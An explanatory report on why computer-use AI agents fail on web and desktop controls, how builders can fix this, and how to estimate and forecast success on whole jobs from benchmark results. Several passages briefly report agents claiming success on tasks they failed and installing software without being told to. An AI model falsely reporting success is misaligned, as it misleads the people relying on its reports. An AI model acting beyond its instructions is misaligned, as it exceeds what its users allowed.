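Once the record of a failed run shows what went wrong, a builder usually has several remedies. Changing what the agent sees may take only a new setting, while improving the harness takes some programming. Bypassing the interface may need permission, retraining needs a model whose weights the builder can change, and only a website's owner can redesign it. It makes sense to try them roughly in that order and repeat the same task after each change. Twenty runs before and twenty after are enough to detect a large improvement, but a rise from 8 passes to 11 could easily be chance.

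### Changing what the agent sees

Guan and colleagues found in ComponentBench that the view of the page affects some models' pass rates far more than others'. The accessibility-tree view also includes the screenshot.

| Model | Screenshot alone | Numbered marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
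| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

The tree most helps models that are weak at interpreting screenshots, such as GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5.4 does slightly better with the screenshot alone. Numbered marks lower GPT-5.4's score by almost seven points, probably because they cover parts of the picture and the model could already find its targets without them.

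GPT-5.4 does better with pixel control than with the tree when pages are uncluttered. On those pages, it passed 86.1% of tasks with pixel control and 81.6% with the tree, but on moderately cluttered pages it passed 72.6% and 82.3%. Only 339 of the tasks had moderate clutter, while 1,751 had none, so the overall average makes pixel control look better relative to the tree than it would be on a busy shopping site. Tight spacing also hurt pixel control more. Averaged over the models, it lowered the pass rate by 13.6 points with pixel control and 4.5 points with the tree.

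The tree is therefore the safer default for real websites, even for a model that scores higher without it on a clean test page. But it can make a strong model slower. GPT-5.4 took an average of 31.9 seconds on the tasks it passed with the tree and 23.0 seconds on those it passed under pixel control. Guan and colleagues also found 52 tasks that agents usually failed with the tree and usually passed under pixel control, compared with 123 that showed the opposite pattern. A harness that accepts both element names and coordinates lets the agent try one when the other has no effect.

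Browser-Use, which adds the page code and more tools, has the best overall score for every model, but not for every type of control. On text and code editors, it beat the average of the other three views by 29 points. Agents often failed when they had to hold a selection with the mouse while clicking on the toolbar, and they have less need to do this when they can address the editor directly. Some of the gain may also come from Browser-Use allowing more actions, an effect Guan and colleagues didn't test separately.

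On drag-and-drop tasks, Browser-Use scored 24 points lower than the other views. GPT-5.4 passed 55% of these tasks with Browser-Use, less than with either the tree view or pixel control. A page detects a drag from a press, a movement and a release at particular positions, and Browser-Use's actions on page elements can't reproduce that sequence properly. A builder who adds page-code access to fix an editor should therefore keep real mouse actions available for everything else.

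### Changing the harness

If the agent chose the right action but the page didn't respond, the next thing to check is the harness. Han built WebFovea for a 2026 contest in which agents had to find information by operating live websites. The agent worked from screenshots and used Claude Opus 4.6. Over four submissions, Han changed only the harness, and the agent's official score on 100 hidden tasks rose from 31.0 to 57.0.

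Plain drop-down lists needed their own action. The browser draws the open list outside the page, so the list never appears in the agent's screenshot. In one task, the model clicked the same drop-down nine times and gave up. WebFovea's new action finds the drop-down at the point the model names and sets the option directly, accepting near matches such as "Vietnam" for "Viet Nam". If no option matches, it returns the list of options. The invisible list may also partly explain why agents did so badly on plain drop-downs in ComponentBench.

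For text boxes, a second action selects the box, clears it, types the text and reads back what the box contains. In a plain date field, it also converts the date to the format the browser expects. Without the read-back, the agent may not notice when a click lands slightly off target and the text goes into another field. Han also found that under the original instructions, the model was supposed to end its text with a line break to submit it, but the harness never pressed Enter.

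Han tested several changes on small sets of tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the misplaced clicks, with some other changes | 24 | 8 | 20 |
| Letting the agent hover to reveal values, with the click correction | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Filling and reading back fields, and pressing Enter | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Raising the limit from 40 steps to 80 | 8 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
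| Telling the model when an action had changed nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The click correction is the first thing to check because it takes little effort and affects every task. The provider had been shrinking the screenshots before passing them to the model, so the model's coordinates referred to a smaller picture. Han shrank the screenshots in advance and scaled the coordinates back up. On one page, clicks that had missed by 122 to 189 pixels then landed within 5 pixels of their targets.

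In the last row, the model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning but kept repeating the same action. Han therefore had the harness limit how often the agent could use certain actions, instead of relying on the model to stop.

The 26-point rise in the official score doesn't show how much the special handling of drop-downs and dates helped. The first submission already included the drop-down action and the click correction, and Han gives no separate result for the drop-down action. Han estimates that about seven of the next ten points came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Each official score comes from a single run on live sites. Still, the same model solved far more tasks by the end, so a builder should look for faults in the harness before paying for a stronger model.

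These fixes are narrow, and the one for plain date fields doesn't help with custom-built calendars. Each test run of 100 tasks also cost Han about $170 to $230.

### Leaving the interface

An agent can sometimes, instead of clicking, run a script, type commands or call a programming interface, which is a set of operations that a program offers to other software. This suits repetitive work with an exact result, such as renaming 300 files, because one short script replaces hundreds of clicks.

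The commands need to fit the task. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks in old and new releases of desktop programs. In an older release of the mapping program QGIS, an agent had to build eleven value ranges for a map one at a time and failed after 33 turns. A newer release can create all the ranges in a single operation, and the same agent finished in 11 turns.

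Wu and colleagues then generated short commands designed for agents and tested them on 368 tasks in eight programs. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 72.3% of the tasks with these commands and 68.5% through the programs' own programming interfaces. With the commands, it also used about 73% fewer tokens, the units of text for which model providers usually charge. A task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, so an agent with one attempt would do worse. No agent in the experiment worked by clicking, so the results can't show how much an agent gains by avoiding the graphical interface.

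Commands return no picture, so an agent can change the wrong thing without noticing. Wu and colleagues therefore paired commands that change a property with commands that read it. Any script that changes data should also read the saved value afterwards.

Web forms are a harder case because they often do more than collect values. A booking form may reject a check-out date that comes before check-in, update the price when the dates change, or ask the user to confirm a fee. If a script writes a date straight into the field, the page's code may never run, and the old price may stay on the screen. A script that sends the final request itself skips every check on the page. Well-built sites repeat the important checks on their servers, but an outsider usually can't tell which checks a server repeats.

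A script or programming interface is a legitimate substitute for clicking if the software's owner offers that route to programs, the user's permissions cover it, and it applies the checks that matter. A hotel chain's documented booking interface would normally qualify, but copying the private requests its web page sends would not. If a form has rejected an entry, switching to a script is the wrong remedy, because the entry may be invalid.

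The choice of remedy also depends on what the agent is for. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers on 70 practice tasks came from shortcuts such as search engines and direct requests for data. The contest was meant to test whether agents could operate websites, so its rules banned these shortcuts and Han removed them. Someone who only wants a published statistic may do better to request it directly from the agency's public data service.

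### Training on simulated software

Builders who can retrain their model can have it practise the control it fails on. Microsoft's *Echoverse* describes twelve simulated applications, including two that each focus on one kind of control. The date-picker application shows six kinds of picker in ten settings and reserves ten other kinds, such as scroll wheels, for testing. After a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from GPT-5.4's successful runs, its score rose from 60.0% to 82.6% on the kinds it had practised and from 34.0% to 54.0% on the others. The second result is the better guide to an unfamiliar website, where the model would still fail almost half the time.

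Poor simulations can make an agent worse. When the model practised short, self-contained tasks, its score on the live recipe site Allrecipes fell from 80% to 75%. Practising longer tasks, in which early steps affected later ones, raised it to 85%. On the AI site Hugging Face, the model scored 48% after the short tasks and 65% after the longer ones, though the difference was only about six tasks out of 37. Microsoft also found a broken guest counter in its simulated booking site. Before the repair, agents could complete only 48% of the affected bookings, and training on those failures would have taught the model to avoid correct actions.

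Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated whole personal computers in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. Their team, from Microsoft Research, the University of North Carolina and elsewhere, is not the one behind OSWorld-Pro. An open model, GLM-5.2, generated fictional people with jobs and contacts, planned their activities day by day, and created the matching files, messages and website records. It then wrote tasks that required a website, typed commands and direct calls to services such as messaging. In one task, the agent has to find a client's approval in a chat, compare surge protectors using files on the computer, add the best one to a shop's basket and tell a colleague. Two have the same listed specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs to choose.

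Agents attempted each task six times, three of them with a hint, and the task had to pass five checks:

- A program and two AI judges agreed on the result of every attempt.
- The task was not already complete at the start.
- At least one attempt succeeded, using all the required routes.
- The three attempts without a hint did not all succeed.
- One of the AI judges kept to its verdict when the system claimed the opposite.

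This process produced 341 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of a test set of 33 on a single attempt, and it had still not solved nine of them (27.3%) after eight attempts. The tasks were possible, since at least one of 24 combinations of model and harness solved each one.

Two Qwen models then trained on the other 308 tasks, first by copying GLM-5.2's runs and then through scored practice. Across eight outside tests, the larger model's average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4 and the smaller one's from 21.8 to 30.0. The larger model did not clearly improve on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks, which were also difficult for GLM-5.2.

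The checks on the tasks mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues repeated the smaller model's copying stage, leaving out one check at a time. With all five checks, the model's average on four tests rose from 22.3% to 31.9%. Without the requirement that the judges agree, it reached only 22.6%, so training on badly graded tasks barely helped.

These results don't show that the models became better at using any particular control, because they could often use commands instead of clicking. Such training also takes a lot of computation. GLM-5.2 processed an average of about 70 million input tokens to create each accepted task. Training makes sense for a developer whose agents fail on the same kind of control across many sites, but it is excessive for one troublesome form.

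### Changing the website

A site's owner can remove the difficulty instead. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built several versions of a word processor with the same functions. The revised versions had larger buttons, more consistent layouts, clearer steps forwards and back, and help in the form of ready-made procedures. In one revision, users could rotate and move an image with explicit controls instead of dragging it.

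With all the changes, an agent using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B went from 13% to 59%, and the two other agents rose from 12% to 54% and from 21% to 61%. The group of changes that included the replacement for dragging added 10 to 27 points by itself. Gains on an ordinary site would probably be smaller, because Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks around the parts they had changed and none of the agents used a leading model. People who compared screenshots of the old and new versions mostly judged them equally good, but they did not use the software.

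Labels help some agents more than others. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how agents respond to advertising, tested three models that read page code on a banner that was a linked image rather than a real button. With descriptive labels, the kind screen readers use, the models clicked the banner in 0, 4 and 10 of 10 trials. With ordinary page text placed just off the screen, they clicked it in 9, 10 and 10. The study also found that agents preferred real buttons throughout. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) reports that a clearer site raised the success rates of all three models it tested.

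For dates, the simplest change is to let people type the date and make the calendar optional. For sliders, it is to add a number box beside the track. None of these studies tested either change on its own, but both replace a precise mouse action with typing, which agents generally do well. But plain controls, such as the browser's own drop-down list, aren't always easier for agents, so site owners should test the new version with the agents their visitors use.

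### One date picker and one slider

Suppose an agent that works from screenshots keeps booking a hotel room for 14 April instead of 14 March. The calendar shows two months side by side, and the record shows that the agent understood the date but clicked the wrong 14. Because the agent chose the wrong target on a crowded page, the builder should first add the accessibility tree to its input. If the tree lists the day as "14 March 2027", the agent can select it by name.

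The tree won't help much if it contains only two entries that both read "14". In that case, the builder can have the harness type the date into the field, press Apply and read the field back to catch a site that expects the month first and rejects 14/03. If the field doesn't accept typing, the next option is a booking API, if the hotel offers one. Setting the date with a script would be a poor choice because the site might not check whether the room is free or update the price.

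Suppose the same agent has to lower the site's maximum price from $500 to $80, and the slider keeps ending up at $85 or $74. The agent has already found the right handle, so the tree alone will probably make little difference, as it did for precise controls in ComponentBench. The builder should change the harness first. Many sliders respond to arrow keys, so a new action could select the handle, press the left arrow repeatedly and stop when the value is $80. If each press lowers the price by $5, that takes 84 presses, which the harness can make in one action.

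Some sliders ignore the keyboard. The harness can then measure the error after each drag, convert it into pixels and correct it.

A shortcut is also reasonable here, because a price filter only changes which hotels the page lists. Many sites include the filter in the web address, so the agent can open an address with a maximum price of 80 and check that no listed price exceeds it. Retraining the model on drags should come last, since even Bout and colleagues' trained model often missed.

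## Estimating the chance that an agent finishes a whole job

A job such as booking a hotel succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so an agent that does everything else well can still fail often because of one control. Suppose a booking has ten steps. The agent gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time, but sets the price slider correctly only 60% of the time. If the steps don't affect one another, the agent finishes 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or 55%, of bookings. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 60%, while getting the slider to 99% would raise it to 90%.

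### The simple formula

If a job has n necessary steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the chance of finishing the job is pⁿ. Guan and colleagues give the example of five interactions at 80% each, which comes to 0.8⁵, or 33%. To finish a 20-step job 90% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each step (the twentieth root of 0.9).

A step here is something that has to go right, however many clicks it takes. An agent that misses a menu and opens it on the second attempt has still completed that step.

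Independence means that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at the others. Without it, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five steps could finish anywhere from 0% to 80% of jobs. If the same runs fail at every step, it finishes 80%, but if every run fails at exactly one step, it finishes none. Guan and colleagues call the 33% a ceiling, but the only firm ceiling is the success rate of the weakest step, which is 80% here.

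### Noticing a failure and trying again

Suppose the agent detects half of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 80% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 88%, and its chance of finishing five steps rises from 33% to 53%.

It may be optimistic to assume that an agent notices half of its failed steps. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents on graphical interfaces, the system reported success in 111 of its 125 failed tasks. The other 14 are 11% of the failures. If an agent noticed only 11% of its failed steps, the five-step figure would be 37%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the failed tasks don't include those in which the agent noticed a mistake and repaired it.

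Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee a recovery either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on coding, scientific analysis and text-terminal tasks. After a first mistake, agents never detected the error in 38.5% of runs and solved the task in only 30.5%. In the terminal tasks, they often noticed the error but stayed stuck.

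*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model to explain why recovery matters so much. At each step, a run that is on track has a 3% chance of going wrong. A run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance per step of failing for good, and some chance of getting back on track. These values are illustrative, not measured. Under these assumptions, an agent that never recovers is on track after 20 steps in 54% of runs. A 10% chance of recovery per step raises that to 73%, and a 50% chance raises it to 90%.

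A tester can't use an agent's overall pass rate to infer how often it recovers from mistakes. Among the eleven models in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest reported recovery rate. This doesn't prove that it is worse at recovering, because a strong model may make its few mistakes in the hardest places.

### When failures share a cause

Steps in the same job often fail for the same reason. If a site's calendars all ignore typed dates, an agent that relies on typing will fail at every one.

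Suppose an agent sets dates correctly 98% of the time on half of all sites and 62% of the time on the other half, for an average of 80%. A job with five dates on one site then succeeds 90% of the time on the easier sites and 9% on the harder ones. The average is 50%, compared with the 33% that the formula gives. The formula therefore underestimates the average success rate when failures cluster by site, but neither figure is much use to someone with one particular site.

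Repeated runs show that failures cluster on certain tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, 20 times each, using software tools rather than a screen. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It passed at least one run on 89.4% of tasks but all 20 on only 10.9%, so its failures were spread across many more tasks. Retrying would help Qwen more than Opus, whose failures tend to recur on the same tasks.

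*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula directly on chains of 20 dependent tasks, which agents performed through programming interfaces. The pass rate for whole chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the separate tasks. Clustering may explain some of this difference, but many chains also didn't require all 20 tasks. Efficient runs skipped some tasks, and the grader checked an earlier result only if a later one depended on it.

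The chains also had their own weak step, which was giving the final answer. Excluding chains that no model passed, the agent put the system into the correct final state in 77% of failed runs but then got the final answer wrong.

Other effects make the formula's estimate too high. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025), phone agents did notably better when people split a job into separate tasks than when the agents received the whole job at once. An agent working alone also has to decide what to do next and carry information between steps, which tests of single controls don't measure.

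### Why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026) examines repeated runs on OSWorld, the test of ordinary desktop tasks. In ten runs per task, Agent S3 with GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The researchers then ran three models three times per task and tested possible causes.

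| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| All three runs | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Single run with clearer instructions | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| With up to five retries | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| With up to five retries and an explanation each time | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

One possible cause was randomness in how models choose their words. When the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models, the share of tasks passed on all three runs rose by about five points for two of them but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. When they changed details such as the wallpaper, cursor size and time zone, Claude's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while Kimi's barely changed.

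Unclear instructions had a larger effect, at least for GPT-5. One task asked the agent to make Times New Roman the default font. The agent changed the default for the open document, but the checker required the change to apply to all future documents. In another task, the instruction named the "Dim screen when inactive" setting, but the checker tested a different one. So part of the measured unreliability comes from the test. The clearer instructions drew on the checker's code, so ordinary users couldn't expect quite the same gain.

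Agents also chose different plans on different runs. When the researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs and refined it once, GPT-5's single-run rate rose further, from 68.1% to 72.5%. Claude and Kimi gained little or nothing, so it is worth testing whether a saved plan helps a particular agent before relying on it.

The retry results give reason for caution about the earlier calculation. If each attempt had an independent 57.6% chance, GPT-5 would have succeeded within six attempts more than 99% of the time. It succeeded only 64.5% of the time, even though the software told it about every failure. Damage left by a failed attempt may affect the next one, but explaining what was wrong raised the rate to 73.0%, so the agent was often repeating a misunderstanding.

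### How many steps to count

The number of steps a person needs can also be a poor guide to n. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists the necessary steps for all 369 OSWorld tasks and compares them with runs by 16 agents. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a growing history. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the researchers thought should take a person under 30 seconds.

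Those agents are now several generations old, and on ComponentBench's short tasks many successful runs matched the human step count. Extra steps still matter when they make the agent reach a step limit or create new chances to damage the work. But a tester shouldn't simply put the agent's total step count into the formula, because some extra steps are harmless and others repair mistakes.

### Using human time instead of steps

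In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed measuring a job by how long it would take a person. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails during the next minute's worth of human work, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks. The reasoning is the same as for pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps.

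Ord compared this model with results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Most of the tasks were in software and research engineering. Judged by eye, the model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that AI models' 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, so Ord's model somewhat overestimates success on short tasks.

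In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a curve with an extra number, k, which is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a declining one. Agents had values of about 0.6. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the two versions give:

| Time a person would need | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
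|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

The curves differ most at very high success rates. Ord notes that the task length for 99% success on this curve is a twentieth of the length on METR's, and that the data can't show which curve is right.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that these curves can't establish a declining hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each of two kinds of task, and completes 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks overall. Its rates on two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, not the 25% that a single constant hazard would give. The hazard seems to decline only because the tasks differ in difficulty.

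Running each task twice helps to separate these possibilities. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to pass the same one-hour task twice as to pass one two-hour task of that kind, so both rates should average 41%. If agents pass the one-hour task both times more often than that, the hazard rises as a task goes on.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in an older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were less clear, and none of its ten strongest models showed a rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even a real rise might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

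Inverted difficulty is a more basic problem with applying a half-life to computer use. A person can drag a window splitter in about five seconds. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed at this 99.9% of the time, but agents in ComponentBench failed most of the splitter tasks. Human time is a poor measure of how hard a job is for an agent when the job includes such a control.

### A procedure for one job

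1. List the steps that must succeed, including the commit and any final report.
2. Test the suspect controls separately, at least 20 times each, with the same model, view and harness as in the real job. Sliders, splitters and resizable columns are good candidates.
3. Multiply the success rates to get a prediction, then run the whole job about 20 times from a fresh start.
4. Compare the two figures, and read the records if they differ widely.

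*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting one run per task. It recommends also estimating how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds every time.

Suppose a hotel booking has six steps. The agent sets the dates correctly in 19 of 20 tests and the price slider in 14 of 20, and the tester assumes a 99% success rate for each of the other four steps. The predicted chance of completing the booking is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.99⁴, or 64%, which is about 13 passes in 20 runs. Both the prediction and the result are uncertain with so few runs, so anything from 7 to 18 passes would be consistent with the prediction.

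If the agent passes only four times, the list probably omits a step, or the agent does worse when it has to manage the whole job. If it passes all 20, it may have found a way around the slider, such as sorting the hotels by price. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. Confirming a 99.5% success rate on a single step would take about 600 tests without a failure, so for long jobs, testing the whole job is more practical than certifying every step.

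The comparison is essential because nobody has yet shown how well ComponentBench's scores, which measure success on single controls, predict success on whole jobs. Guan and colleagues leave that question to future work.

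## Forecasting what agents will be able to do

A measured success rate describes one agent at one time, but anyone planning a year ahead has to guess what later agents will be able to do. People often guess by difficulty projection, which means judging what an AI can do by how hard the task would be for a person. This can make them too pessimistic or too optimistic. Someone who sees an agent struggle with a slider may conclude that it is years away from being useful, while someone who reads that a model has disproved a famous conjecture may conclude that it will soon handle expense claims.

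OSWorld, the test of ordinary desktop tasks, is a good case for studying both mistakes because its scores go back to 2024 and researchers have looked closely at what those scores measure.

### Two years of OSWorld scores

When XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. Agents have improved since then, according to figures from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, Cross's *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (2026), and R&D World (2026).

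| Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at the test's release | About 12% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from screenshots alone | 14.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S | 72.6% |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% |

Within two years of the 2024 scores, agents had improved enough to disprove the view that they were far from doing simple office chores. Forecasters who expected fast progress were more accurate. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast a score of 65% by the middle of that year, which agents reached a few months late.

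The comparison with people is less clear. Agent S beat the human figure of 72.36% by 0.24 percentage points, which is less than one of the test's 361 tasks. The human figure also came from college students working on an older version of the test. XLANG Lab released a corrected version (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025), and Epoch AI found that it changed most of the instructions and checking programs. People would probably do better on the corrected tasks too, so an agent score of 85% and a human score of 72% don't show that agents now lead by 13 points.

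### How much clicking the test requires

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and judged that about 15% need only typed commands, such as force-quitting a frozen program. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. One such task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above, which takes a person many actions but needs only a few lines of code. Some models used scripts even when their harness had no tool for running code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed spreadsheet software without being told to.

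An agent could therefore earn the first 45 points of an OSWorld score with little use of the mouse, but the later points are better evidence that it can operate programs. If an agent passes every task that needs little clicking, it has to earn only 25 of the remaining 55 points to score 70%, which means passing 45% of the tasks that depend on the interface. To score 85%, it has to pass at least 73% of them. The gains of 2026 must include a real improvement in operating programs, unless agents have found scripts for tasks that Epoch AI thought needed clicking.

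The tasks are also short, with a median of six actions and only 5% taking more than 50. About a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors that cause correct work to be marked wrong or bad work to be marked correct. In one task, a user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the checker accepts any smaller size, including an unreadable 10%. Because of these errors, a difference of two or three points between leading models means very little, and a score near 85% leaves little room to measure further progress.

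### A test with longer jobs

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 jobs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one job, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide to the company's old claims portal, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering an employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. The agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records that only the user can resolve.

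Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but it finished only 20.6% of the jobs, compared with 83.5% on the original test. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%, and letting it take 500 steps instead of 150 made almost no difference. Success also fell as the jobs got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the jobs that should take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model finished any that should take more than 163 minutes.

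The median job is about 48 times as long as the median task in the original test. Under the constant-hazard model, which multiplies success rates, a success rate of 83.5% would therefore fall to 0.835⁴⁸, or about 0.02%. Ord's later curve, with its declining hazard (k = 0.6), predicts about 16%. That is surprisingly close to the actual 20.6%, though partly by luck, since the value of k comes from other tasks and the calculation treats every job as having the median length. Still, a forecaster who had used the simple formula would have concluded that agents could almost never finish long jobs, when one could already finish a fifth of them.

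According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents rarely failed at basic clicking or coding. They forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. If this is right, fixing sliders and date pickers would only slightly improve scores on long tasks.

### What the August scores count

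By late August, people were citing much higher numbers. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, finished only 28.25% of the jobs, but Cross reported its partial score of 73% as a success rate and concluded that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

Epoch AI explains that a job counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and each job has about 27. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that fills in an expense claim correctly but never submits it might get a high partial score, even though the employee would not get paid.

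The makers' pages confirm that the large jump comes mostly from the change of measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels the model's 72.6% as a partial score on the offline part of an August revision. The comparable June figure is therefore 54.8%, not 20.6%, and even that comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others either.

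Steel, a company that runs a leaderboard for such tests, records who ran each test and under which rules. The last column below is calculated from the two before it. If an agent finishes a share c of the jobs and has a partial score s, its average score on the unfinished jobs is (s − c)/(1 − c).

| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial score | Jobs finished | Average on unfinished jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
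| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's makers | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline jobs only | 72.6% | Not given | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

Snorkel AI and Simular helped make the test. The best agents now finish around 30% of the jobs, or about 40% if the modified version is no easier. This is a substantial gain since June, but much less than the headlines imply. The ranking also depends on the measure, because Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but finishes fewer jobs. Steel lists no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

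Speed and cost changed too. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per job, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents were much slower than people on ComponentBench's single controls, but on these longer jobs they may now be faster, at least when they succeed. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per finished job. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt for Sai, or about $56 per finished job. Neither per-job figure includes the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

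### Progress differs by field

In July 2025, METR compared models' time horizons across fields. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on many tests of coding, mathematics and science, but only about two minutes on tests of computer use, including OSWorld. OSWorld's design may explain part of this gap, since half of its tasks take people two minutes or less.

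The longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough update. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished less than a quarter of the jobs shorter than 45 minutes, so their time horizon on this kind of work was still below 45 minutes in June 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 59 minutes on METR's mostly software tasks in early 2025. That suggests computer use lags software work by more than a year, though the OSWorld 2.0 jobs contain deliberate complications, such as conflicting records, that make them harder than their length implies.

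The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how unevenly one new model can improve. All the figures are OpenAI's own.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Pointing at items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Working by typed commands (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Long computer jobs (OSWorld 2.0, partial score) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
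| Life-science work (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Pointing errors fell by about two-thirds, but the score on long computer jobs rose by only seven points. This fits the claim that clicking accuracy is no longer the main limit on agents in long jobs. It also means a forecaster can't use a large gain in mathematics, or even in pointing, to predict how much a model will improve at filing expense claims.

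### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

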